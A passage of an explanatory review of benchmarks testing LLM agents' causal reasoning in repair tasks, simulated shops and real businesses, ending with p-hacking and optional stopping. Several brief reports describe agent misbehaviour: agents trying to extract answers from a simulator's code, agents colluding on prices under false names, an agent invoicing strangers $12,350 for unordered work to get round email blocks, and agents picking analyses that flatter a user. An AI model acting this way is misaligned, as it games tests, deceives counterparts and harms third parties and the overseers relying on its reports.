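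Every model did poorly on worlds with competing causes or hidden subtypes. Together, these make up about 45% of the worlds that GPT-6 Astra failed to repair. When two causes each explain part of a loss, fixing one restores only part of the output, and agents rarely recommended fixes for both. In a business, an agent might find that a slow checkout page is reducing sales, fix it, see sales recover halfway and never discover that the site's search had broken in the same week. GPT-6 Astra did much better on synergy pairs, which also need two controls, possibly because neither control does much alone, so the agent keeps looking instead of stopping after a partial recovery.

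In the hidden subtype worlds, the agent has to write a rule for which units to treat. Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right rule in three of its 60 attempts, but in all three it left out the fix for the second cause.

### Where the investigations stopped

A simulator can score any combination of settings, so Chen and colleagues could grade every experiment as if it were the agent's final answer and see how far each investigation got. The table shows the percentage of worlds in which a model reached each milestone in its first run.

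| Model | Tested a true lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
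| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 43 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The two GPT models nearly always found a true lever and pushed it the right way, but they failed to fully repair the loss in about half of the worlds. Their failed answers mostly lacked a second lever or the right dose. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same problem more severely. It tested a lever in the helpful direction in 54% of worlds but ran a working fix in only 6%. These agents had found a cause of the loss, so causal misidentification does not explain why they did not complete the repair.

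Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, when choosing what to test. It did not test a true lever on its own in 41% of worlds, and it tested one in the helpful direction in only 44%. Chen and colleagues point out that in the confounded and selection worlds, the correlation in the records can suggest the wrong direction. An agent that uses the correlation to choose which way to move a control has made a causal mistake before running the experiment. It could avoid this by testing both directions, which would take one more experiment.

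Agents that had run a working fix recommended it in 95% of cases, which suggests that they rarely cling to a correlation after their own experiment has contradicted it. But this is the easiest step, since an agent can get it right by picking the experiment with the best result. Agents correctly explained the cause for only 55% of the working fixes. Their other explanations were wrong or incomplete, which could mislead them the next time the system failed.

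### Answering a stated question

The same models look much better when somebody tells them what to investigate. In ACED-QUERY, the other part of the test, the agent also gets a simulated world and can request data or run interventions, but it starts with a specific question. The simplest questions are yes/no, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of the 17 models tested on this part got at least 96% of these right with at least one of the three agent designs that Chen and colleagues tried. Answering without any data gave about 50%.

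Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100% on the yes/no questions and up to 90% on a harder set, in which agents had to list all the causes of a variable or choose an action that met certain conditions. But it almost never repaired a failing system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored between 62% and 94% on the yes/no questions, depending on the agent design. The limit of four turns per question may have lowered its scores, since some models lost accuracy when writing code used up their turns.

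A yes/no question such as "Did the new checkout page raise sales?" names the two variables to compare. In a repair task such as "sales are down, please fix it", the agent has to choose them itself. A company that tests its agent on yes/no questions cannot infer much from the results about how the agent would do on repair tasks.

Agents also failed to use good evidence in some question tasks. In runs with no turn limit, about a third of the failures came after the agent had obtained data that supported the right answer. The hardest decisions had a safety condition, such as detecting a disease earlier without causing more false alarms. Agents got 45% to 55% of these right, depending on the design. Such decisions require an agent to compare each possible action on two outcomes, just as a company that wants more sales has to check that a change does not also raise refunds.

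### A script that starts from correlations

Chen and colleagues also wrote a short program that uses no language model and allowed it the same 15 experiments. The program measures one batch and ranks all the controls by how strongly their settings correlate with the outcome. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the best one or two. The program repaired 51% of the worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. On the full set of 540 worlds, it repaired 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Opus 5.5.

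The script can do well on a test designed to penalize agents for trusting correlations because it uses correlations only to choose what to test, then uses the experimental results to determine what works. A control that affects the outcome will usually correlate with it, even if confounding changes the size or sign of the correlation. Because the sign may be wrong, the script tests both directions. Random choices of controls and doses repaired only 13% of worlds, so the ranking clearly helped.

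Correlations are therefore useful for choosing which experiments to run, even in worlds where they are a poor basis for decisions. An agent that ignored correlations because they can mislead would waste many of its experiments. The script also shows that a repair rate of about 50% requires very little causal understanding, so the agents' scores are less impressive than they look on their own.

The script repaired none of the worlds with competing causes or a hidden subtype, and it did poorly at naming the cause. It can only rank controls whose settings already vary in the records. If a shop has never offered free returns, for example, its sales data can't show whether they correlate with anything, so someone has to think of trying them. An LLM might well do this better than a script, but ACED-REPAIR doesn't test that because it lists all the options.

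The comparison was also slightly unfair to the agents. The script kept all its data in memory, while the agents saw only the last result and their own notes, unless they wrote code to look at earlier data.

### Notes, budgets and repeated runs

Chen and colleagues measured how much this restriction mattered by showing five models the full history of their work on every turn. GPT-6 Astra then repaired 65% of the worlds instead of 50%, which put it ahead of the script, and its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Qwen3.8-27B's acceptance rate rose from 4% to 19%. Opus 5.5 repaired more worlds (52% instead of 39%) but explained hardly any more of them. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not clearly change. So for some models, part of the failure was poor note-taking, which a company can fix by giving the agent access to a complete log of past tests.

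More experiments also helped Opus 5.5, the only model for which Chen and colleagues varied the budget. With 30 experiments instead of 15, its acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30%. With eight experiments, it repaired 26% of worlds instead of 39%, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The effects of these changes need to be compared with how much the results vary when nothing changes. In three runs with the same worlds and instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol had 43%, 22% and 31% of the worlds accepted. Opus 5.5 varied much less, at 17%, 17% and 19%. A company that tried an agent like GPT-6.1 Sol only once on a set of problems could easily misjudge how good it is. There were also seven comparisons with two measures each, so an occasional result below p = 0.05 is expected by chance. The evidence that the larger budget had an effect (p = 0.04) is therefore weaker than the evidence that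 full history did.

### Survivors with broken antennas

In ACED-REPAIR, the agent can correct for misleading records by running an experiment. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, makes this harder by also hiding part of what happens in the experiments. The agent designs a drone by deciding how much protection to give each of seven parts, such as the engine, the wings and the antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which the simulator tests on 1,000 drones. The agent learns how many drones survive, but it can inspect the damage only on the survivors.

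In a group of scenarios called the antenna trap, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Storms sometimes break the antenna, which makes the drone harder to detect. Suppose storms break the antennas of 50 out of 100 drones. Of those 50 drones, 40 return, compared with 20 of the 50 with working antennas. The agent sees 60 survivors, two thirds of which have broken antennas. It may conclude that antennas are a weak point and protect them better. If this kept all 100 antennas working, only 40 drones would return, compared with 80 if storms broke them all.

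This is selection bias, as in the sign-up form example. A subscription company has the same problem if it surveys only current customers about what annoys them, because the customers who were most annoyed have already left.

None of the 30 models that played the game came close to the best possible design. The best model was Claude Opus 4.5, whose drones survived 68.0% of the time on average, compared with 78% to 85% for the best designs. Submitting the initial design unchanged gave a survival rate of 49.0%, and choosing the protection levels at random gave 52.0%. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason made no consistent difference.

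The agents also had to explain their designs, and other language models graded the explanations. Only 5% to 7% of sessions got any credit for causal reasoning, though the graders agreed only moderately on these scores, so the exact figure is uncertain. A few designs did well even though the agent had not understood why, much like the unexplained repairs in ACED.

When Chen and colleagues removed selection bias from the game, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. This gain of 8.7 points is a fairly direct estimate of how much the bias lowered survival. Even without the bias, the agents were still below the optimum, so the rest of the gap must have other causes, such as too little exploration. In 74% of the sessions with the antenna trap, the agent tried no more than two protection levels for at least one part.

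In about 10% of these sessions, the agent found a good setting for the antenna and then moved away from it. Opus 4.5, for instance, once tried a design with an antenna protection of 5 and saw 70% of the drones survive, but it submitted a design with 10. The agent seems to have failed to learn from its experiment in such cases, though the small batches gave it some reason to doubt the result. If an agent divides its 200 drones equally among ten batches, each batch has 20, and a design with a true survival rate of 70% will often have an observed rate anywhere from 50% to 90%. An agent that doubts a result should test the same design again. Agents in ACED-REPAIR nearly always kept a working fix, perhaps partly because the batches there had 400 units.

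Some agents also tried to extract the answer from the simulator's software instead of running experiments. The researchers blocked this before collecting their main results.

### Good predictions and early stopping

An agent can also make correct predictions while being wrong about the causes. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of invented crystals and let them change the properties of one crystal to see how its frequency responded. The agents then had to predict the frequency of another crystal and draw a graph of what causes what. Yang and colleagues scored the graph from 0 to 1, where 1 means it has all the right arrows and no others.

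Given only records, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases with six variables, but its causal graphs scored only 0.47. When it could also run interventions, its graph score rose to 0.80 and its prediction accuracy fell to 80%. This fits the theory that an agent can predict well from records that don't establish what causes what. A company that judged an agent by its sales forecasts would have preferred the version with only records, even though its causal graphs were less accurate.

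Agents in CausaLab typically left about half of their interventions unused, whether they succeeded or failed. In failed runs, the final theory often contradicted data the agent had already collected. Making the agent check its theory against those data before answering raised the share of correct predictions from 48% to 60% in worlds with four variables. Yang and colleagues describe the problem as overconfidence, which may also partly explain why agents in ACED-REPAIR stopped after fixing one of two causes.

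*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) also found that language models claimed too many causal links. On a score from 0% to 100% for recovering a causal graph, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 31.7%, GPT-5.4 got 22.9%, and a classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions got 42.7%. A randomly drawn graph got 23.6%, so the test did not yet distinguish knowledge from luck well. The paper presents these results as a check on the test itself.

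### Tests that cannot prove the agent wrong

Agents may also choose experiments that are unlikely to change their minds. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a classic puzzle from psychology. The player learns that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and can test other triples. A player who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits. If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", the player could test such triples forever without noticing the mistake, while trying 1, 2, 7 would reveal it at once.

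The eleven models in the study, which are now old, tended to choose triples that fitted their current guess. Telling them to look for counterexamples raised the average share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%. A business agent would make the same mistake if it thought free delivery attracted new customers and therefore tested it only on them, because it would never find out that free delivery works equally well on everyone.

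If the agent's guess is too broad, a test that fits the guess can prove it wrong. But such a test can't reveal that a guess is narrower than the truth, which was the most common case in the similar games of *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026).

Finding causes that work only in combination requires a different kind of search. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let people and models experiment with a machine that certain objects could switch on. Either of two objects was enough in the first version, while the second required both on the machine together. GPT-5 solved all 24 trials of the first version and 22 of the second, but DeepSeek's reasoning model solved 24 and 8, and o4-mini solved 18 and 6. People also found the second version harder: 34 out of 51 solved it, compared with 48 out of 51 for the first.

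The newer models differed in a similar way on the synergy pairs in ACED-REPAIR. GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of them and Opus 5.5 repaired 3%. An agent that changes one control at a time can easily miss a pair. Testing every pair of 25 controls would take 300 experiments, so the agent has to change several controls at once and then work out which mattered.

### Failures of search and failures of causal reasoning

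A low score in these tests does not by itself show that an agent mistakes correlations for effects. An agent could fully understand confounding and still score low because it never tries the right control. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about ACED, and say that separating failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search would require further controlled experiments.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated A/B testing system. The agent has a budget for records and experiments and must find out which variables, all with meaningless names, directly affect an outcome. In one test, Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a ready-made set of experimental results instead of having it run its own experiments. When each result came from changing one variable and holding all the others fixed, the model identified the direct causes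 correctly in 14 of 15 simulated worlds. When the other variables were free to respond, it identified them correctly in only 9.

Across all 13 models, Liu and colleagues traced 94.5% of the errors to how the agents collected evidence and the rest to how they interpreted it. Often the agent had never tested the variable. This supports the view that search is the main problem, but the figure overstates the case because it also includes errors from experiments in which the agent did not hold the other variables fixed, and deciding what to hold fixed requires causal reasoning. In worlds where some variables act through others, such experiments accounted for 44% of the errors.

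Not all of these errors would matter to a business. Suppose that a reminder email leads people to visit a website, and the visits lead to purchases. An A/B test of the email would show that it raises purchases. In this benchmark, an agent that called the email a direct cause of purchases would be wrong, because the email works only through the visits. But a company deciding whether to send the email needs to know the effect that the A/B test measures. The distinction matters when the company wants to know why the email works, or whether it would still work if the website were down.

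With a budget 125 times as large, the agent found exactly the right causes in 78% of worlds, up from 17%. Errors from never testing a variable disappeared, and most of the remaining errors came from not holding the other variables fixed. A written five-step procedure reduced that problem more than the larger budget did. With the procedure, three models that had never run a properly controlled experiment on their own ran about three to four in each world. They then found the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of worlds, while GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without the procedure.

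The two benchmarks suggest that current agents fail more often by not finding or finishing the right experiment than by believing a correlation despite experimental evidence against it. They still make causal mistakes, mainly in deciding what to test and in which direction. A company can guard against both problems without a better model by requiring the agent to test both directions, keep a full log and use up its budget before it answers.

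### Invented worlds and newer models

These worlds differ from a real company in several ways, only some of which make the test harder. The random roles in ACED-REPAIR make the agent's knowledge of the subject useless, and may even make it a handicap. An agent that knows a lot about greenhouses will have firm ideas about which controls matter. Those ideas would save it many experiments in a real greenhouse, but in these worlds they are no better than chance. Chen and colleagues assigned the roles at random so that a model could not succeed by reciting facts, and they suggest adding worlds in which knowledge narrows the search without giving away the answer.

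In other respects the simulations are too easy. Repairing the irrigation raises yield by about half, whereas the median advertisement in the Facebook experiments raised purchases by 5%. A batch of 400 customers would be far too small to detect an effect of that size. ACED also leaves out changes over time and measurement error, so an agent never has to determine whether sales rose because of its new price or because of the holidays. Its experiments give results immediately, but fifteen A/B tests in a row would take a company at least six weeks if each lasted three days, and almost four years if each lasted three months.

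These results also call for caution because the models tested are out of date. Newer models have already replaced even the leaders on ACED, and the best score in CausalGame belongs to a model several generations old. Progress on tasks like these can be fast. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved every world in a set where several other recent models solved far fewer. Tasks with competing causes and hidden subtypes are more likely to reveal a lasting weakness, because the strongest models in October 2026 still failed at least 94% of them.

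## Agents that run a whole business, simulated or real

The agents in ACED got a list of controls and a new batch of 400 units for every experiment. An agent that runs a shop gets no such list, and its sales records reflect its own choices of products, prices and stock. If a vending machine sells few drinks on a Tuesday, perhaps few people were thirsty, or perhaps the agent set the price too high or stocked so few drinks that the machine ran out at noon.

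### Demand that an empty shelf hides

Suppose a vending machine starts each day with 10 cans of a drink, and 18 customers want one. The machine records 10 sales. An agent that reads sales as demand orders 10 cans for the next day and sells all of them again. Its forecast looks perfect every day, while the machine loses 8 sales a day. Longer records would not reveal the mistake, because

recorded sales = min(demand, stock)

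and with a stock of 10, a demand of 10 and a demand of 100 leave the same record.

If demand varies, the error can grow with each order, because a smaller order lowers the recorded sales that the agent uses to set the next one. Suppose 6 customers come on quiet days and 18 on busy days, equally often, for an average of 12. With 10 cans in the machine, recorded sales are 6 and 10, which average 8. An agent that stocks the average of past sales cuts its order to 8. Recorded sales are then 6 and 8, so it cuts to 7, and it ends up near 6, half the true average demand.

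An agent can avoid this problem by estimating demand from the time of each sale, if the machine logs it. For example, if all 10 cans sell in the first five hours of a nine-hour day and customers arrive evenly, the agent can estimate demand at 18 cans a day. If the machine doesn't log sale times, the agent can stock 25 cans for a few days and see how many sell, though some will go unsold.

### A price cut at the start of summer

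An agent runs a shop that buys bottled water for $1.00 a bottle and sells it for $2.00. In spring the shop sells 100 bottles a week. In early summer the agent cuts the price to $1.80. Sales rise to 150 bottles and weekly profit rises from $100 to $120, so the agent records that the cut worked. But the warm weather alone would have raised sales to 135 bottles at the old price, for a profit of $135, so the cut actually reduced weekly profit by $15.

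The agent may then use its mistaken estimate to set the next price. If a 10% price cut had really raised sales by half, water would have a price elasticity of about −3.8, meaning sales rise roughly 3.8% for each 1% off the price. The most profitable price would be about $1.35. The true elasticity in this example is −1, so at $1.35 the shop would sell 200 bottles and make only $70 in profit.

The season is a confounder here. An agent with many machines could cut the price on a random half of them, since summer affects both halves. An agent with a single shop could switch between the two prices in random order for several weeks.

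Hu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *EcoGym*, built a simulated shop where this mistake is easy to make. Demand follows the formula

demand = base × season × (price / reference price)^elasticity

and the agent sees neither the season nor the elasticity. Depending on the product, the seasonal cycle lasts 30 to 90 days and moves demand up and down by 10% to 80%. Elasticity is −1 for necessities and as strong as −3 for things like sweets. Sales also cannot exceed stock, so empty shelves hide demand too. The agent has four actions a day for a simulated year, to look for products, order them and set prices.

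Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average net worth of 11,272 and Gemini 3 Flash with 5,676, while the other seven models finished between 933 and 2,125. Gemini 3 Pro set prices often early on, then settled into a routine of reordering stock. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sensible way to save effort. It may also have reduced the model's earnings, because the first few weeks cover only part of a 90-day cycle, and an agent that stops testing prices then cannot separate the effect of price from the effect of the cycle. The net worth figures don't show whether this happened.

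### Twenty machines and a rule that beat four agents

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 20 vending machines to run for 180 simulated days at sites such as factories, campuses, homes and offices. They fitted much of the demand model to six months of real sales from 99 machines. Each agent started with 40,000 Chinese yuan, chose among 1,372 products, waited about three days for deliveries and paid 35 yuan each time staff visited a machine. The agents never saw unmet demand.

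Stock also affects demand directly in this simulator, because people buy more from a full machine. Products are half as appealing when the machine is only a quarter full. An agent that responds to poor sales by stocking less therefore reduces sales further. The instructions mention this effect but give no numbers.

Five models each ran the business three times. The baseline was a rule-based program that sets stock targets from the last 30 days and adjusts prices through small trials. The pricing column gives the estimated profit lost to wrong prices, in yuan per machine per day, given the products and stock the agent had chosen.

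| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Shelf space in use | Stock wasted | Lost to pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 0.60% | 30.18 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 65% | 0.17% | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 0.27% | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 1.85% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 0.16% | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 0.60% | 3.29 |

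The most profitable agent was the worst at pricing by this measure. This may be partly an artefact, because a well-stocked machine has more profit to lose from a wrong price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best prices and the least waste, and would look like a careful manager from its own records, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all site-days.

Sonnet and Kimi K3 often had the missing products in the warehouse but had failed to send anyone to load them, so Sonnet probably did not mistake low sales for low demand. The four failures that Shi and colleagues describe in detail are also practical. For example, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, although it already had 2,158 units of one of them. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to distribute stock it did not have, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later. None of the four is clearly a case of mistaking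 correlation for causation, and only the rule-based program in the study ran deliberate price trials.

### Buying and pricing by trial and error

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler tasks in which the agent has 100 attempts to learn a hidden formula from the results. In the procurement task, the agent has a budget and a menu of equipment deals, and after each attempt it learns how many workers its purchases would support. Products in the same category can replace each other, while products in different categories complement each other. With two categories, the formula is the square root of the product of the two categories' totals.

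Suppose an agent has 16 units of effectiveness in one category and 1 in the other, enough to support √(16 × 1) = 4 workers. Adding three units to the strong category raises this to about 4.4, but adding three to the weak one raises it to 8. The effect of a purchase depends on what else the agent has bought, so an agent that writes down "this deal adds four workers" after one trial will be wrong later.

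On the easiest level, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best plan averaged 73% of the optimum and GPT-4o's 44%. On the hardest level, with 100 products, their best plans averaged 55% and 9%. The same purchase always gives the same result, so neither chance nor a hidden common cause can explain the low scores. The agents either searched badly or did not work out the formula.

The pricing task is closer to the bottled water case. Market conditions drift steadily or in waves, so when the agent changes a price, the change in profit from one period to the next reflects both the new price and the drift. Over the last 50 periods, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 83% of the possible profit with one product and 59% with ten. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do much better on both tasks.

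### What agents wrote about the causes of their losses

An agent's profits are weak evidence of what it believed, and its notes may be better evidence. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, compared agents' notes with the known workings of SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler. The agent does the buying for 90 days, starting each morning with a fresh conversation and its own notebook. The wholesaler serves walk-in shoppers and six restaurants and caterers. In two thirds of the tasks, a business customer that receives less than it ordered gradually orders less over the following weeks. The agent can prevent this by buying locally to cover shortfalls, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

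To respond well, the agent has to connect falling orders with deliveries it missed weeks earlier. Nine models completed 323 runs with such customers. In 69 runs (21%), the agent wrote down the connection, and in 12 (4%) it also protected all six customers within three days of the note. The 21% probably understates how many agents understood, because an agent that protected all the customers early had no falling orders to explain. Failing to act after identifying the cause is harder to excuse. Grok 4.7 wrote down the right cause in 26 runs but did not act on it within three days in any of them.

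On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly blamed outside demand for falling orders, and it did not switch on the protection until day 71. In another run, Gemini 4 Argon protected two customers on day 2. By day 10, their orders had held steady, while the other four customers' orders had fallen by 40% to 50%. The agent correctly concluded that its own shortfalls were to blame and protected the other four that morning. This is good causal reasoning, whether or not the agent planned the comparison. It resembles difference-in-differences, although the agent did not pick the two customers at random.

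The agents also often ignored their own forecasts. In 107 of the 136 cases where an agent had written down how much of a product it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Only three of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, and all nine models in the detailed analysis bought less than the rule did. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol understood that they were running short, but they raised their orders in only 8 of the 50 cases where their notes called for restocking. Bansal and colleagues reran those episodes with the restocking orders placed, and the business gained 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

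In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) took a similar view of a simulated clothing shop. In 26% of 693 trials, agents restocked too little or too late and left shelves empty. The paper attributes this to how the agents used their limited number of actions. One agent noticed that its second-best sellers were running out and added, "I never restocked them."

Agents can also find causes where there are none. In an example from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), demand varied at random around a constant level, but a model identified a "notable downward trend" in three periods and interpreted it as the end of an earlier surge. On data of this kind, a conventional ordering algorithm scored 0.78 and the language model 0.62. In another example, demand did jump, and the model detected the change and raised its forecast from 100 to 220. A tendency to infer explanations from a few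 numbers could help when demand has changed but hurt when it is only varying at random.

### Rivals, office shops and a café

The best-known test of an agent running a shop is Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. An agent runs one simulated vending machine for a year and deals with hostile suppliers and late deliveries, and its score is averaged over five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on an Andon Labs contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street and could email each other under false names. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

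Rivals make a price experiment harder to interpret. If one agent cuts its price for a week and the others follow, its sales that week don't show what the cut would have done if the others hadn't reacted. The final balance also depends on who kept to the agreement, which is unrelated to how well an agent understands its customers.

Andon Labs also runs real vending machines. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had installed seven in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Project Vend, its collaboration with Anthropic described by IntuitionLabs, is part of the same effort to move from simulation to real shops. Customers of the seven machines can request products on Slack, so the agent can learn of demand for drinks that the machine has never stocked. But a request doesn't commit anyone to buy, and the people who ask may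 differ from those who buy, so an agent would still need to stock a small amount and count the sales.

A real business can't be rerun under a different manager, so it is hard to tell how much the manager affected its profits. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before GPT took over. Even if the café did better afterwards, the reason could be the season or an increase in regular customers. Andon Labs now copies live businesses into simulations so that researchers can start several agents from the same day. Comparisons between these agents are fair only if the simulated customers respond as the real ones would.

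### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) is a company's account of a single trial. Each of seven agents got a computer, a bank account with $300, an email address, and a way to take payments, and was told to make as much money as it could in 72 hours. The agents sent 2,797 emails and drew 11 genuine visitors. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself, and their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.

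Qwen 3.8 offered to audit public software projects. When email providers limited or blocked its messages, it began sending invoices, because the payment company Stripe delivers those itself. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. The agent treated delivery as the obstacle to sales, although it had no evidence that people who did receive its offers wanted to pay. Grok 4.5 also acted on an untested causal guess. It chose to rewrite CVs because "people pay for that pain point immediately", and then sent mass emails to job seekers. The unordered invoices and mass emails were worse failures than the agents' untested assumptions about their customers. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices.

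The trial cannot show whether any of the business ideas was good or how the models rank in causal reasoning. Even if one visitor in five would normally buy, 11 visitors would produce no sale about 9% of the time, and the trial had only 11 visitors for all seven businesses. The emails are stronger evidence, since nearly 2,800 of them led to no sales, but some never arrived and others went repeatedly to the same people. Almost every agent was also inactive for most of the 72 hours, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break.

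### Finding out which kind of failure cost the money

Profit scores mix causal errors with failures of planning, memory and conduct, so separating them requires measuring something else, beginning with what the agent believes. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models order stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks and explain every order in writing. All four named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, such as a congested port, usually within a week, but two of them spent more on average than a simple ordering rule that ignored every warning sign. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed the congestion, then cited 104 units in transit as a reason not to order more, even though many of them were stuck behind it. The instructions had told the models which kinds of problem could occur, so the test covers diagnosis rather than the discovery of unknown causes.

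An agent's actions can also reveal its beliefs. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulated a software company for 500 days and measured the share of each customer group's advertising budget that went to the channel that worked best for that group. Random spending would put 20% there. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 exceeded that share, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell below it. This share is a much closer measure of causal knowledge than the final bank balance, which was lower for every model than for a rule-based program.

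In a simulation, researchers can also rerun the same business with one thing changed:

- **Show the agent its unmet demand and the effect of the season.** The extra profit estimates what misreading them had cost.
- **Carry out the agent's own written plan.** The gain estimates the cost of not acting on what it knew, as in the restocking test by Bansal and colleagues.
- **Improve its memory.** In EcoGym, one added memory system raised Gemini 3 Pro's net worth from 11,282 to 18,939 with the same customers and prices to discover.
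- **Replace the agent.** *CEO Arena* (2026) puts a reference program in charge of the same company under the same conditions, which also shows how much the agent's presence changed its rivals' results.

The most direct test of causal understanding would be to ask the agent, before it changes a price, how much it expects to sell at the old price and at the new one. A simulator can then run both prices to check the predictions. A company with real vending machines cannot repeat the week, but it can keep the old price on a few randomly chosen machines and compare their sales with the agent's prediction for that price.

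## Agents analysing results for a user who wants a positive one

An agent that keeps the old price on a few randomly chosen vending machines has a fair comparison. It still has to decide what to count, when to stop the experiment and how to describe the result, and a mistake in any of these can lead it to report a useless price cut as a success. The risk is greater when the manager has already said which result they want.

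The agent may lack the knowledge to choose the right analysis. It may identify several defensible analyses and choose the one that gives the positive result the user wants. Or it may run a sound analysis and then misreport the estimate. Better statistical training helps with the first problem, but it could make an agent that picks favourable analyses better at finding them.

### Twenty metrics and one lucky result

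Analysts usually judge a test by its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. A change with no effect therefore has a 5% chance of producing a false positive if the analyst runs only one test on one metric.

Suppose a shop changes the colour of a button, which affects nothing, and its agent checks 20 metrics such as visits, purchases and refunds. If the metrics are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant is

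1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Real metrics are correlated, so the true figure would usually be lower, though still well above 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%, but real effects become harder to detect. The manager can apply the correction only if the agent reports how many metrics it looked at.

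In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave the coding agent Claude Code data on the behaviour of 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month, with a p-value of 0.019. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent made many comparisons. Even a table with only ten unrelated columns has 45 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair gives a p-value of 0.019 or less is about 58%.

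An agent can also test a single metric in many ways. If it can choose whether to exclude refunded orders, suspected bots and customers who joined during the test, it has eight versions of the same comparison. Running all eight and reporting only the best is p-hacking. An analyst can get a similar result innocently, by making each choice after seeing the data and stopping once the answer looks sensible. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

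### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the agent plans a 20-day test, checks the p-value every evening and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05. If the change does nothing, the chance of a false positive is about 25%. With only five evenly spaced checks, it is still 14%. With no end date, a significant result is certain eventually, because random variation will at some point make the difference between the arms large enough to count as significant. People who run tests have always been tempted to peek, but an agent can do it every minute with almost no effort.

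Johari, Koomen and colleagues (2022), in *Always Valid Inference*, developed p-values that an analyst can check as often as they like. If the change has no effect, then for any stopping time *T*, including "when it looks good",

P(p_T ≤ α) ≤ α

Their method keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and measures how much better the data fit a range of possible effects than no effect. If there is no effect, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, just as a gambler who makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. A result is therefore significant at the 5% level once the score reaches 20, and the p-value at any moment is 1 divided by the highest score so far.

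This protection makes small effects harder to detect. In the coupon test with 5,000 customers per arm, an ordinary test needs a gap of about 1.5 percentage points for significance, while an always-valid test needs roughly 2.3, depending on how the analyst tunes it. However, the always-valid test lets the agent stop early when an effect is large. The trade-off is worthwhile for an agent that watches its tests continuously, but the always-valid test doesn't correct for testing the 20 metrics.

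### Missing users and adverts that reach different people

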